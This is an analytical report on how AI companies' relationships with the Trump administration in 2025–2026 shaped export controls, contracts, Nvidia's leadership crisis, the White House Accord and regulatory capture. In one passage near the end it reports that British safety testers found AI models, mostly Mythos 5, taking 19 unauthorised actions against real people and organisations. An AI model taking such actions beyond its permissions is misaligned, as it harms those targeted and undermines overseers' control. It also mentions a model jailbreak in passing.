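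The day before, a journalist had asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), he replied, "We trust Anthropic. They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." This is the best evidence of why relations improved, because Lutnick had imposed the controls and was speaking on the record. He mentioned the company's compliance and avoided naming its chief executive. He did not say that anyone had persuaded him the jailbreak was minor.

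Amodei then tested the new goodwill by publishing an essay on 12 September that called for slower AI development. Trump rejected the idea in a series of posts, one of which named him. Someone sent the White House a hostile brief about Amodei's "deep Democratic ties". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the Pentagon's two supply chain risk labels.

Two days later Trump had dinner with Amodei at the White House, CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* confirmed. It was their first one-on-one meeting. Amodei had missed a state dinner with other technology executives the week before because of a scheduling conflict, and Trump then invited him personally, a source told Axios. When Anthropic first suggested such a meeting months earlier, some people advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president, according to a senior official.

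The dinner gave Amodei access to Trump but brought no visible change in policy, and the Pentagon's remaining label stayed in force. Hours beforehand, Trump had said that they would discuss the proposed slowdown and that he was for "Let's go and let's win" (Constantin, 2026, *Let’s go and let’s win*). Trump also had a practical reason to be friendly. He was to host the heads of the AI companies two days later, on the day of the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that would have looked weak without a leading lab.

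The government's need for Anthropic's models explains the April improvement in relations better than outreach does. The company had not dropped its lawsuits or accepted the Pentagon's terms, and it still employed the people Sacks had complained about. But it had a model that could protect or endanger the banking system. The Pentagon, which had found other suppliers, remained hostile. Need may also explain why Mythos 5, which companies wanted for defending important systems, came back five days before Fable. However, Mythos 5 was also easier to approve because it had only a few vetted users.

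The government's need for Mythos explains the events of June less well. The model was as useful then as it had been in April, yet Lutnick's order took the newest version away even from trusted partners. Officials feared the model for the same ability that made them want it, so its value did not protect Anthropic. Changing the safeguards, making commitments and sending someone other than Amodei all plausibly helped to end the dispute, but only the last is outreach in the sense that critics usually mean. There is least reason to credit hired connections, because Anthropic had taken on consultants from Trump's circle by mid-April and officials still gave it only 90 minutes in June.

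## What closeness to the administration brought other firms

Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's companies did much of what Anthropic's critics recommend. Their leaders spent time with Trump, praised him in public and built personal ties to him or his cabinet. Each company got something that a hired lobbyist could hardly have obtained, but also failed to get something else it badly wanted.

### Nvidia's chips and the Chinese market

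Reuters' *Trump's Close Ties to Nvidia's Huang Scrutinized After Foreign Intelligence Concerns* (2026) called Jensen Huang one of the president's closest allies in Silicon Valley. Huang travelled with Trump to the Gulf, promised to build AI systems in America and contributed to the White House ballroom. In October 2026 Trump presented him with the National Medal of Science, as pictured in Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). Huang most wanted the government's permission to sell AI chips to China.

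| Date | Decision | Result for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Government requires a licence for the H20, a chip made for China | $4.5 billion charge |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Sales can resume |
| August 2025 | Trump asks for 15% of the H20's Chinese revenue | Permission at a price |
| November 2025 | Trump reserves the best Blackwell chips for the United States | Request fails |
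| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200, for a 25% share | Largest success |
| May to November 2026 | Trump three times approves action on suspected chip diversion | Commerce Department delays it |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce restricts sales to data centres abroad | New licences needed |

The H20 decision is the best evidence that Huang's access mattered, because the government reversed itself within days of his meeting with Trump. Huang also criticised the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and Congress then dropped it from that year's defence bill.

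Other officials limited what Huang could get from Trump. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huang wanted Trump to discuss Blackwell sales with Chinese President Xi Jinping in October 2025, and that Marco Rubio and other senior advisers talked Trump out of it. Trump also could not make China buy Nvidia's chips. Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of the H20, and in February 2026 Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales there.

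In 2026, Howard Lutnick may have been more useful to Nvidia than Trump was, if Axios' sources are right that he delayed controls the president had approved. His department issued the rule on overseas data centres four days after Huang resigned. The rule is 132 pages long, so the department must have started writing it before he left. By the time it came out, the scandal around Huang had also given Lutnick a strong reason to look strict, so the timing doesn't show that Huang had been holding the rule back.

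### Huang's resignation and return

The scandal began with reports of an undisclosed relationship between Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. A classified memo on the matter, overseen by Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, had leaked. Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026) relays an account that the memo stated the CIA's findings more strongly than the CIA's own report did and led to Huang's exit. Rubio already opposed the chip sales, but reporting a possible foreign intelligence operation is also part of his job.

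The memo can't be the whole explanation. According to *Jensen out* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026), Trump and Nvidia's board both stood by Huang at first, and he lost their support only after a second disclosure, about his conduct inside the company. Nvidia had lost more than $1 trillion in market value by the time it announced his resignation early on 12 November.

Much of the rest is still allegation. US officials suspect the former Megaspeed executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, but Huang does not believe she was a Chinese asset, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Investigators are examining whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A Justice Department official said on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Huang now accepts that smugglers have taken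 Nvidia's chips into China, after long denying it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Huang was chief executive again eleven days after resigning. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) traces how Trump's support grew. On 16 November Trump said he "would not mind" Huang's return. The next day Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. On 20 November Trump said Huang should apologise and return, and on 22 November he publicly urged the board to reinstate him. Semafor reported that Trump also joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang's return. The White House confirmed that Trump was "totally involved".

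Other officials spent that weekend planning Huang's return as CEO, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). The board wanted to know whether he was a security threat. "We gave him assurance at least with everything we know," Trump said in an interview quoted in Tangermann's *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (2026). Nvidia cited the government's advice when it announced that the directors had voted unanimously for Huang. The administration therefore vouched for him while federal authorities were still investigating Nvidia's business.

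This was an extraordinary favour, but friendship may not have been the main reason for it. Nvidia's fall had pulled the whole stock market down, and Trump's appeals became more insistent as prices dropped. He told a reporter that the slide had "probably" influenced him, though the long term mattered more (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*). Nvidia's shares rose by about a third and the S&P 500 by 5% when Huang returned (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*), so Trump would have had some reason to want him back even if he had disliked him.

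Trump's help also had limits. Huang's security clearance ended when he resigned, and the government had not restored it by 4 December, according to *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (CBS News, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission has opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors. On 3 December, Huang faced about three hours of hostile questions from both parties on the Senate Banking Committee. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say," and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

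### OpenAI and Stargate

On 21 January 2025, Trump's first full day back in office, Sam Altman joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and other partners to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Trump promised to use emergency powers to help supply them with electricity. The government put in no money, and builders had started work on the first site, in Texas, the year before. The event gave Trump a huge investment to announce and OpenAI a presidential endorsement that could reassure investors and local officials.

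Musk, who was then working for Trump, said publicly that the partners did not have the money. Trump dismissed this. In May 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, Musk also tried to block OpenAI's data centre deal in the United Arab Emirates unless it included his own AI company, xAI. The White House reviewed the terms and went ahead. Musk was closer to Trump than any other executive at the time, so personal closeness did not decide the outcome. Trump wanted a deal to show for his Gulf trip, and Altman was offering one.

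OpenAI had less success when it wanted something that required federal money or an act of Congress. It asked for a federal law to override state AI rules, but Congress did not pass one. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such rules in court, a much weaker remedy because an executive order can't cancel a state law. A month earlier, OpenAI's finance chief had suggested the government might provide a "backstop" for loans to build data centres. David Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees.

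Trump also had no control over some of OpenAI's most important approvals. OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, both Democrats, to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company. They consented in October 2025, with conditions on safety and on the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's good standing with the White House did not prevent the delay to GPT-5.6 either.

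### Meta's antitrust case

Mark Zuckerberg set out to repair his relations with Trump soon after the 2024 election. He dined with Trump at Mar-a-Lago, ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States, closed its diversity programmes and put Trump's friend Dana White on the board. Meta also paid to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended accounts and promoted a Republican to run its global affairs. Zuckerberg said he thought the fact-checkers had been too politically biased, so he may have wanted some of these changes anyway.

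Meta most wanted to end the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case, which could have forced it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The agency had sued in December 2020, during Trump's first term. Zuckerberg lobbied Trump in person for a settlement. The Wall Street Journal reported that he offered the agency $450 million and later about $1 billion, but that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wanted at least $18 billion. Trump did not overrule Ferguson, and the trial began on 14 April 2025.

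Meta won the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against it in November 2025. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly, largely because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. Trump is very unlikely to have secured the ruling as a favour to Meta, since he had called for Boasberg's impeachment that March over a deportation case. The agency appealed in January 2026, after Zuckerberg had been courting Trump for more than a year.

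Meta got more help abroad. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries that tax American technology companies' digital services, and Bloomberg reported that Zuckerberg had discussed those taxes with him days earlier. But Google and Amazon also pay such taxes, and Trump had opposed the taxes in his first term. Zuckerberg was pressing for something Trump already believed in, whereas in the antitrust case he was asking Trump to abandon a lawsuit that Trump's own appointees wanted to pursue.

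### Musk's break with Trump

Musk had the closest tie to the administration. He was the largest donor of the 2024 campaign, and from January 2025 he led Trump's effort to cut federal spending and staff. He left at the end of May and attacked the president's budget bill as wasteful. On 5 June he and Trump quarrelled in public, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Tesla's shares fell 14% that day. Congress passed the bill, which ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars.

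SpaceX kept most of its contracts. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials reviewed them for possible cuts and found that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them. On 14 July, less than six weeks after the quarrel, the Pentagon also gave Musk's AI company, xAI, an agreement worth up to $200 million, the same maximum it offered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The Pentagon did this days after xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages. Wired reported that the posts led the agency that buys technology for the rest of the government to drop its plans to offer Grok, until the White House told it in August to put Grok back. Musk and Trump appeared together in public again in September. By early 2026 xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and SpaceX had bought the company.

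Musk has since regained at least some of his access. Fried and colleagues reported that Trump consulted him in November 2026 before approving action against suspected chip smugglers. Musk also lobbied for Huang's return. He has a business interest in both matters, since his AI business buys many Nvidia chips and competes with Chinese developers.

### How the ties failed

Each of these relationships belonged more to one executive than to a company. When Huang resigned, Nvidia still had its lobbyists and an experienced interim chief, Colette Kress, but Trump campaigned to get Huang back instead of offering to work with her. Musk's argument with Trump over a budget bill put contracts for rockets and satellites at risk. Anthropic could replace Amodei with Tom Brown in its talks with the government partly because Amodei had no friendship with Trump.

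Opposition from other officials hurt executives even while the president remained friendly to them. Rubio opposed Huang on Blackwell sales, and Ferguson resisted Zuckerberg. The New York Times reported that Sergio Gor, Trump's head of personnel, showed the president that Jared Isaacman, Musk's choice to run NASA, had donated to Democrats. Trump withdrew the nomination the day after Musk's farewell at the White House, though he nominated Isaacman again that November.

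Public attention makes such opposition more likely. Well before the midterms, Leicht argued in *The Devil You Know* that Trump's allies in the technology industry had influence mainly on issues few voters cared about, because they could offer expertise, money and credibility but few votes. He expected them to lose influence as AI became a mainstream political issue and other Republicans took an interest. He considered Nvidia a partial exception because so much of the economy and the stock market depended on it.

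Closeness to a politician can also drive away customers and staff. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), economists at Yale compared sales in more and less Democratic counties. They estimated that Tesla would have sold between 1 million and 1.26 million more cars in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025 without Musk's political activity. That period begins with his purchase of Twitter, so his work for Trump accounts for only part of the loss. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT in a day nearly quadrupled after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement. Both reactions were more to the deal and how OpenAI made it than to Altman's friendliness with Trump, but customers who already disliked that friendliness probably had less patience with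 the company.

Democrats also hold a firm's closeness to the administration against it. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren attacked Huang and "his friends in the Trump administration" for selling out national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren is the senior Democrat on the committee, which her party will control from January. Nvidia's problem is not only partisan, though, since Republicans on the committee were just as harsh.

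### Why the cases cannot prove cause

The firms also wanted different things from the government. Nvidia wanted to sell more products abroad, which suited a president who likes trade deals. OpenAI and Meta wanted to get rid of state AI laws, as the White House did. Anthropic supported some of those laws, asked for tighter controls on chips and refused a contract term that the Pentagon demanded of everyone. An administration that ignored friendship and looked only at policy would also have treated Anthropic worst. No company has both Anthropic's positions and Huang's access, so there is no case that would show whether friendship or policy explains the difference in treatment.

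Huang's access may also be a result of Nvidia's importance, since officials have good reason to befriend the head of a company whose shares can move the whole stock market. If so, a smaller firm could not get the same treatment by imitating him.

Musk's case is the most informative because his companies dealt with Trump before, during and after the two men's break. SpaceX and xAI did not lose business in the summer of 2025, which suggests that friendship with the president was not essential. But the break lasted only a few months, and the Pentagon had probably started work on the xAI agreement while Musk was still in the government. Trump may also have expected to make up with him. Anthropic, which had less to offer Trump and no history of friendship with him, could not count on the same patience.

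Even a simple count of favours and setbacks can be misleading. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. OpenAI, Meta and xAI received orders and Anthropic did not, most likely because it requires its users to be adults. The orders are therefore probably not evidence that courting Trump harmed the other three.

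## Who gets a hearing when policy runs on relationships

When a few executives and officials settle AI policy, they also affect people who took no part, including smaller developers, researchers and voters. That matters to the public even if every company involved is satisfied. In 2025 and 2026, executives influenced American AI policy well before anyone announced it, by attending the right dinner, describing a risk first or writing the first draft.

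### The guest lists of 2025

On 4 September 2025 Trump hosted a dinner for technology leaders where discussions centred on AI, according to the White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025). The list of attendees in Smith's *Meet all 33 Silicon Valley power players at Trump’s high-profile tech dinner* (2025) includes the heads of Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Trump's chief fundraiser and his pollster, but nobody from Anthropic, Congress, a university or an advocacy group. Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner* (2025) noted that many of the chief executives had given to Trump's inauguration fund and that the industry was pressing for a hands-off approach to AI.

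The dinner probably settled little. Trump asked Mark Zuckerberg how much Meta would invest in the United States, Zuckerberg answered $600 billion through 2028, and the guests took turns praising their host. Absence from the guest list is also weak evidence that someone lacked influence. Jensen Huang was absent, and Smith explains that Huang prefers to meet people one-on-one. Anthropic had no such private access to Trump, but the list does not show whether he had invited anyone from the company.

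Two weeks later King Charles gave a state banquet for Trump at Windsor Castle, with Huang, Sam Altman and Apple's Tim Cook among the guests. The next day the British and American governments signed an agreement on AI and other technologies, which officials had negotiated before the banquet. The banquet still gave those executives an evening with the leaders of two governments that were making policy for their industry, an opportunity that small developers and consumer groups did not have.

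### Who reaches officials first

In May 2026 the White House was preparing an executive order on the oversight of powerful new models. It put the order on hold after Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks objected, according to unnamed people who spoke to Semafor. They said the three men succeeded because they could appeal to officials on the National Economic Council and in Vice President Vance's office who already favoured fast development. This fits well with Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying works by helping allies.

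OpenAI supported the order, so the companies did not all want the same thing. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that many of Trump's own supporters also favour regulating AI. It is hard to tell how much the three men achieved. The order on advanced AI that Trump signed on 2 June, like the earlier one, provided for oversight without a licence.

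Semafor's sources also said the White House had given OpenAI approval to seek state regulation, although an earlier executive order threatened states that passed AI rules the administration disliked. Anthropic's support for state laws had led Sacks to accuse it of regulatory capture. The two companies wanted different laws in Illinois that spring, so the White House may have been judging the laws rather than the companies. Even so, a company should not need the president's approval to lobby a state legislature, and a company without White House contacts could hardly have gotten it.

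Timing also matters when officials have to judge a technical risk quickly. In June, Andy Jassy's warning about the Fable 5 jailbreak reached Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent before the export controls, while the independent experts who disagreed published their letter afterwards. Jassy may have been right to speak up, but a university researcher with evidence that the jailbreak was harmless could not have reached Bessent by phone that afternoon.

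On 4 August the White House briefed AI companies on the voluntary framework that followed from the June order. Developers can give the government up to 30 days to review a highly capable model before its release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. According to a source in the article, only a handful of companies were in the briefing room, and officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that determine which models the review covers. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers of these models can't tell whether the exclusion will save them work or lose them customers who prefer government-approved models.

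Anthropic attended the White House meeting five weeks after the government lifted the export controls on the company's models. Its size and the importance of its models got it a place, even though its relations with the administration were still fragile. Smaller developers that had not quarrelled with the administration were absent.

In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. ARI is an advocacy group with ties to Public First, so it is not neutral, but the signatories ranged from the libertarian Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might withhold some parts for security reasons, but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that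 Congress needed to see it to write a law.

### How Zuckerberg's draft became the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September 2026, began as a conversation at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that Zuckerberg talked there with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang gathered support for it. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. All the sources are anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but two outlets confirmed the main points separately.

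The executives agreed to the text at a White House lunch. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) lists 31 people who had accepted the invitation. Everyone named was an official, an executive or an investor, and Johnson was the only member of Congress. The Democrats, who won control of both chambers five weeks later, had nobody there, and neither did universities or groups representing consumers and workers.

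OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page agreement. It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It originally had no penalties or timetable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the lunch, but neither company signed. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said he would choose someone to oversee it after consulting the industry (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*).

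Whoever writes the first draft decides what the others have to argue against. Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development two weeks earlier, while Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from such calls. The Accord that Amodei signed instead covered controls and audits within each company, and he told reporters it was only a start. Zuckerberg may not have changed the outcome, though, because Trump had already rejected a slowdown, and an Accord that Amodei drafted would probably have had to leave out a call for one too.

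The companies have also had a say in putting the Accord into practice. On 3 December officials met the six signatories and set dates, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The dates make the Accord easier to check, but each company still hires its own auditor. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made a broader objection in October in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

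President Biden's White House obtained voluntary promises from AI companies before Trump's did. By September 2023, 15 companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, had promised to test models before release and to share information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The 15 also included smaller developers such as Cohere and Stability, which had no part in the Accord.

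### What research on capture has found

The best-known study of regulatory capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 17 experts. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, the capture of academic researchers in 10 and the management of information in nine. Seven experts mentioned the influence companies gain from their prestige, and the same number mentioned influence through the media.

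The experts worried most that AI companies would bring about no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. The last worry could apply to Anthropic. If a safety-focused lab persuades officials to spend their limited time on catastrophic risks, those officials may neglect discrimination or fraud, even if the lab is sincere.

Interviews can show how experts think influence works but not how often it changes a decision. Wei and colleagues also finished their study before Trump's second term. Still, the events of 2026 fit their emphasis on agenda-setting. The draft accord in front of the guests at the lunch was Zuckerberg's, so he did not have to defeat a stricter one.

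*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI policy is especially open to capture because innovation is fast, resources are concentrated in a few companies, and regulators know less than the companies do. Policymakers who recognise that they lack expertise turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. The paper warns that hasty regulation may increase these companies' power. But the shelved order and the Accord show that companies can also gain influence when Congress does nothing, so avoiding legislation is not a safeguard against capture.

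Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety practices to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Anthropic publishes a great deal of safety research and could benefit in this way. But it has also asked for binding laws, which a company that wanted only voluntary standards would have little reason to do.

### The case against rule by favour

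Several critics of the Pentagon's action think the problem is that policy depends on companies' relationships with the president, not just that he listens to the wrong companies. If they are right, Anthropic could not solve it by building better relationships.

In Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*, former White House adviser Dean Ball argues that the state should set "broad rules that are intended to be timeless and universal" and then apply them. Ball would have accepted a cancelled contract, but he objected that the Pentagon had treated an American company like a foreign adversary for refusing terms of business. He said he could no longer recommend starting an AI company in the United States. His reasoning would apply equally to a Democratic president who punished xAI.

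Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, was more concerned with Congress. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, she wrote that "some men in a room" were setting the terms for AI in warfare without democratic input, and that those terms might not survive the next political change. Four senior senators from both parties had asked Anthropic and the Pentagon to keep negotiating, but their letter came as the talks were about to end. Duffy also pointed out that OpenAI was relying on its right to cancel, and that Anthropic had assumed it too could walk away.

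Brianna Rosen of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that a company's usage policy is a poor substitute for law, so a win for Anthropic would not have satisfied her. The Pentagon's main rule on testing autonomous weapons, for example, is an internal directive, not a statute. OpenAI negotiated its safeguards hurriedly, in private and without oversight from Congress. Neither company's terms protected foreigners from mass surveillance, and nobody represented foreigners in the negotiations.

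All three wrote before the courts ruled. The D.C. Circuit has since upheld one of the two supply chain risk labels, which weakens the claim that the Pentagon acted without legal authority. The ruling does not address Rosen's complaint, because a court can only apply the laws that Congress has passed.

Anthropic exercised similar discretion when it chose, in consultation with the government, which organisations could use Mythos. A hospital or small software company that needed the model to find flaws in its own systems had no published criteria to meet and no right to appeal.

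Defenders of personal judgement reasonably reply that a law written in 2024 could not have anticipated a model like Mythos, and that some of the evidence about such a model is secret. An official who has to act within hours can't wait for a rule. A company's past honesty is also evidence of how it will behave, and ignoring it would be foolish.

American law already allows such judgements in other fields. Bank examiners rate the quality of a bank's management, and procurement officers consider a contractor's past performance. But they have to use stated criteria and keep a written record, and the bank or contractor can contest the result. The reply therefore justifies giving officials discretion, especially in an emergency, but not keeping the criteria secret for months afterwards or treating a company's political donations as evidence of its honesty.

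### How Europe and Britain handle access

The European Union took much longer over its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, the EU's executive. About 1,000 people and organisations could take part. Signing is voluntary, but the code describes how companies can meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

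| | Biden commitments, 2023 | EU code, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main drafters | White House and companies | Independent experts | Zuckerberg, then Huang and officials |
| Drafts open to comment | No | Yes | No |
| Signatories | 15 companies by September 2023 | More than 20 companies | Six companies |
| Binding law behind it | No | Yes | No |

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the companies still had privileged access. Developers of general-purpose models attended special workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings where few could speak. One reason to hear the developers separately was that they would have to follow the code and knew what was technically feasible. But the critics could compare successive drafts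 and object to particular changes, which nobody outside a small circle could do with the Accord.

Meta refused to sign the EU code, saying the text created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Fourteen months later, Zuckerberg was in Washington drafting rules for the whole industry.

Britain publishes more about the jobs that ministers take when they leave office. In October 2025 Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, became an adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft. The committee that reviewed such appointments published its advice, which warned that the companies might appear to gain unfair access and told Sunak not to lobby the government for them until July 2026, two years after he had left office. In December 2025 George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer, joined OpenAI. He had left the government in 2016, so the restrictions no longer applied to him.

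Sunak's government founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests Anthropic's models for the British state. There is no sign that the institute has been lenient. According to Nolan, it found in tests in July 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The British system let the public see the possible conflict of interest and compare it with the institute's conduct, but the committee could only advise and could not punish a former minister who ignored it.

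### What would make connections less valuable

Published criteria would have made the most difference in June. If the Commerce Department had stated in advance how serious a jailbreak must be before it restricts a model, Anthropic could have argued about evidence instead of its attitude, and Howard Lutnick would have had to explain how the jailbreak met the standard. Smaller developers would also have known whether the August framework covered them. Officials could publish what the tests measure and who decides, while keeping some test questions secret so that developers can't train a model to pass them.

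A 90-minute deadline is too short for open comment, but comment could have helped with the August framework, which officials spent two months developing, and with the November chip rule, where the Commerce Department skipped it. The minimum standards that the Accord's signatories must adopt by 31 January could still go out for comment.

Evidence from other industries suggests that companies may keep their advantage even when the process is open. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined about 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules and found that agencies changed their rules to suit businesses but not other commenters. Wagner (2010) warned that companies can submit so much technical material that other groups can't afford to keep up. Researchers have begun to study public comments on AI policy too. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), for example, examines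 how comments introduce evidence to regulators. An open process does at least let others read companies' arguments and answer them.

Meeting logs are easier to introduce but would have revealed little about the main events of 2026. British ministers publish their official meetings with outside organisations every quarter. The Obama administration released White House visitor logs, which made Brown and Huang's research possible. Trump's first administration stopped releasing them. A visitor log would not have recorded Jassy's phone call or Zuckerberg's conversation at a state dinner.

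The Federal Communications Commission has a stronger rule. In many of its proceedings, anyone who argues a position to officials in private must file a public summary, usually within two business days. A similar rule for AI policy would have let other companies and researchers see what Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks said about the May order in time to respond. The rule would need an exception for secret information, and companies would try to use that exception often.

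An independent regulator would change more, because a company would gain less from befriending a cabinet member who no longer made the decisions. Representative Lori Trahan wants advanced AI overseen by a civilian agency whose work the public can see and question, instead of by national security officials. But Congress may struggle to protect such an agency from the president. Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, and the Supreme Court let him keep one of them out of office while it considered her case.

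Ball opposes a central regulator for a different reason. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that AI companies could capture it, and that professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, might use it to protect themselves. He proposed that government-licensed private bodies certify developers who opt in. This would spread power among several organisations, but developers could pick the most lenient one, much as the Accord's signatories can pick their own auditors.

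A regulator would also need its own technical staff, or it would depend on the companies for information as cabinet members do now. The Commerce Department's testing centre already has such staff, but Lutnick imposed the export controls without publishing any technical finding from them. A law could require him to obtain and publish their assessment before he restricts a model, or within a few days if the danger is urgent.

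## The charge of neglect, premise by premise

Congress would need years to write clear rules or create an independent regulator, and until then AI companies have to deal with the officials in office. Anthropic's critics think it handled those officials badly. Their criticism can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Personal trust between officials and companies decided matters that are important for AI safety.
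2. Safety-focused labs invested less in that trust than their rivals did.
3. More investment would have led to better outcomes.
4. It would not have cost the labs the qualities that make them worth having.

The best-known critics each defend only part of this charge. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington group that argues for AI regulation from the right. He told Kahn that Anthropic had probably "underestimated the necessity of building relationships and of the influence of money", but he doubts it could have changed course without losing staff and customers. Reed Albergotti, technology editor of Semafor, thinks the company could have avoided its clashes with the government by communicating better. The unnamed official who called Anthropic "politically naive" criticised its judgement but did not claim that better politics would have made AI safer.

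A setback for Anthropic is also not necessarily a setback for safety, but the two overlapped in 2026. The Pentagon turned to a supplier with weaker limits on military use, and the June export controls took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to repair their own systems.

### Whether trust decided the outcomes

Most of the evidence that trust mattered comes from anonymous officials. One told Axios in June that everybody had called Anthropic a bad actor, that some officials had argued for giving it a chance, and that those officials now had doubts. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had done a poor job of appreciating "the ideological differences".

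But officials also had reasons that had little to do with personal relations. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. A commentary in Fortune (2026) described the Pentagon dispute as a question of whether elected officials or company executives set the limits of national defence. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* (Bokhari, 2026), published in a conservative magazine, blamed the company's refusal to embrace openness and competition, which is a complaint about policy.

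Some of these disagreements predate the administration. Kahn notes that David Sacks warned in 2023 that leading labs would push for rules only they could meet. JD Vance, then a senator, said in July 2024 that hasty regulation would entrench the big technology companies. Neither man held a White House post yet, so Anthropic's conduct towards the administration can't explain those views.

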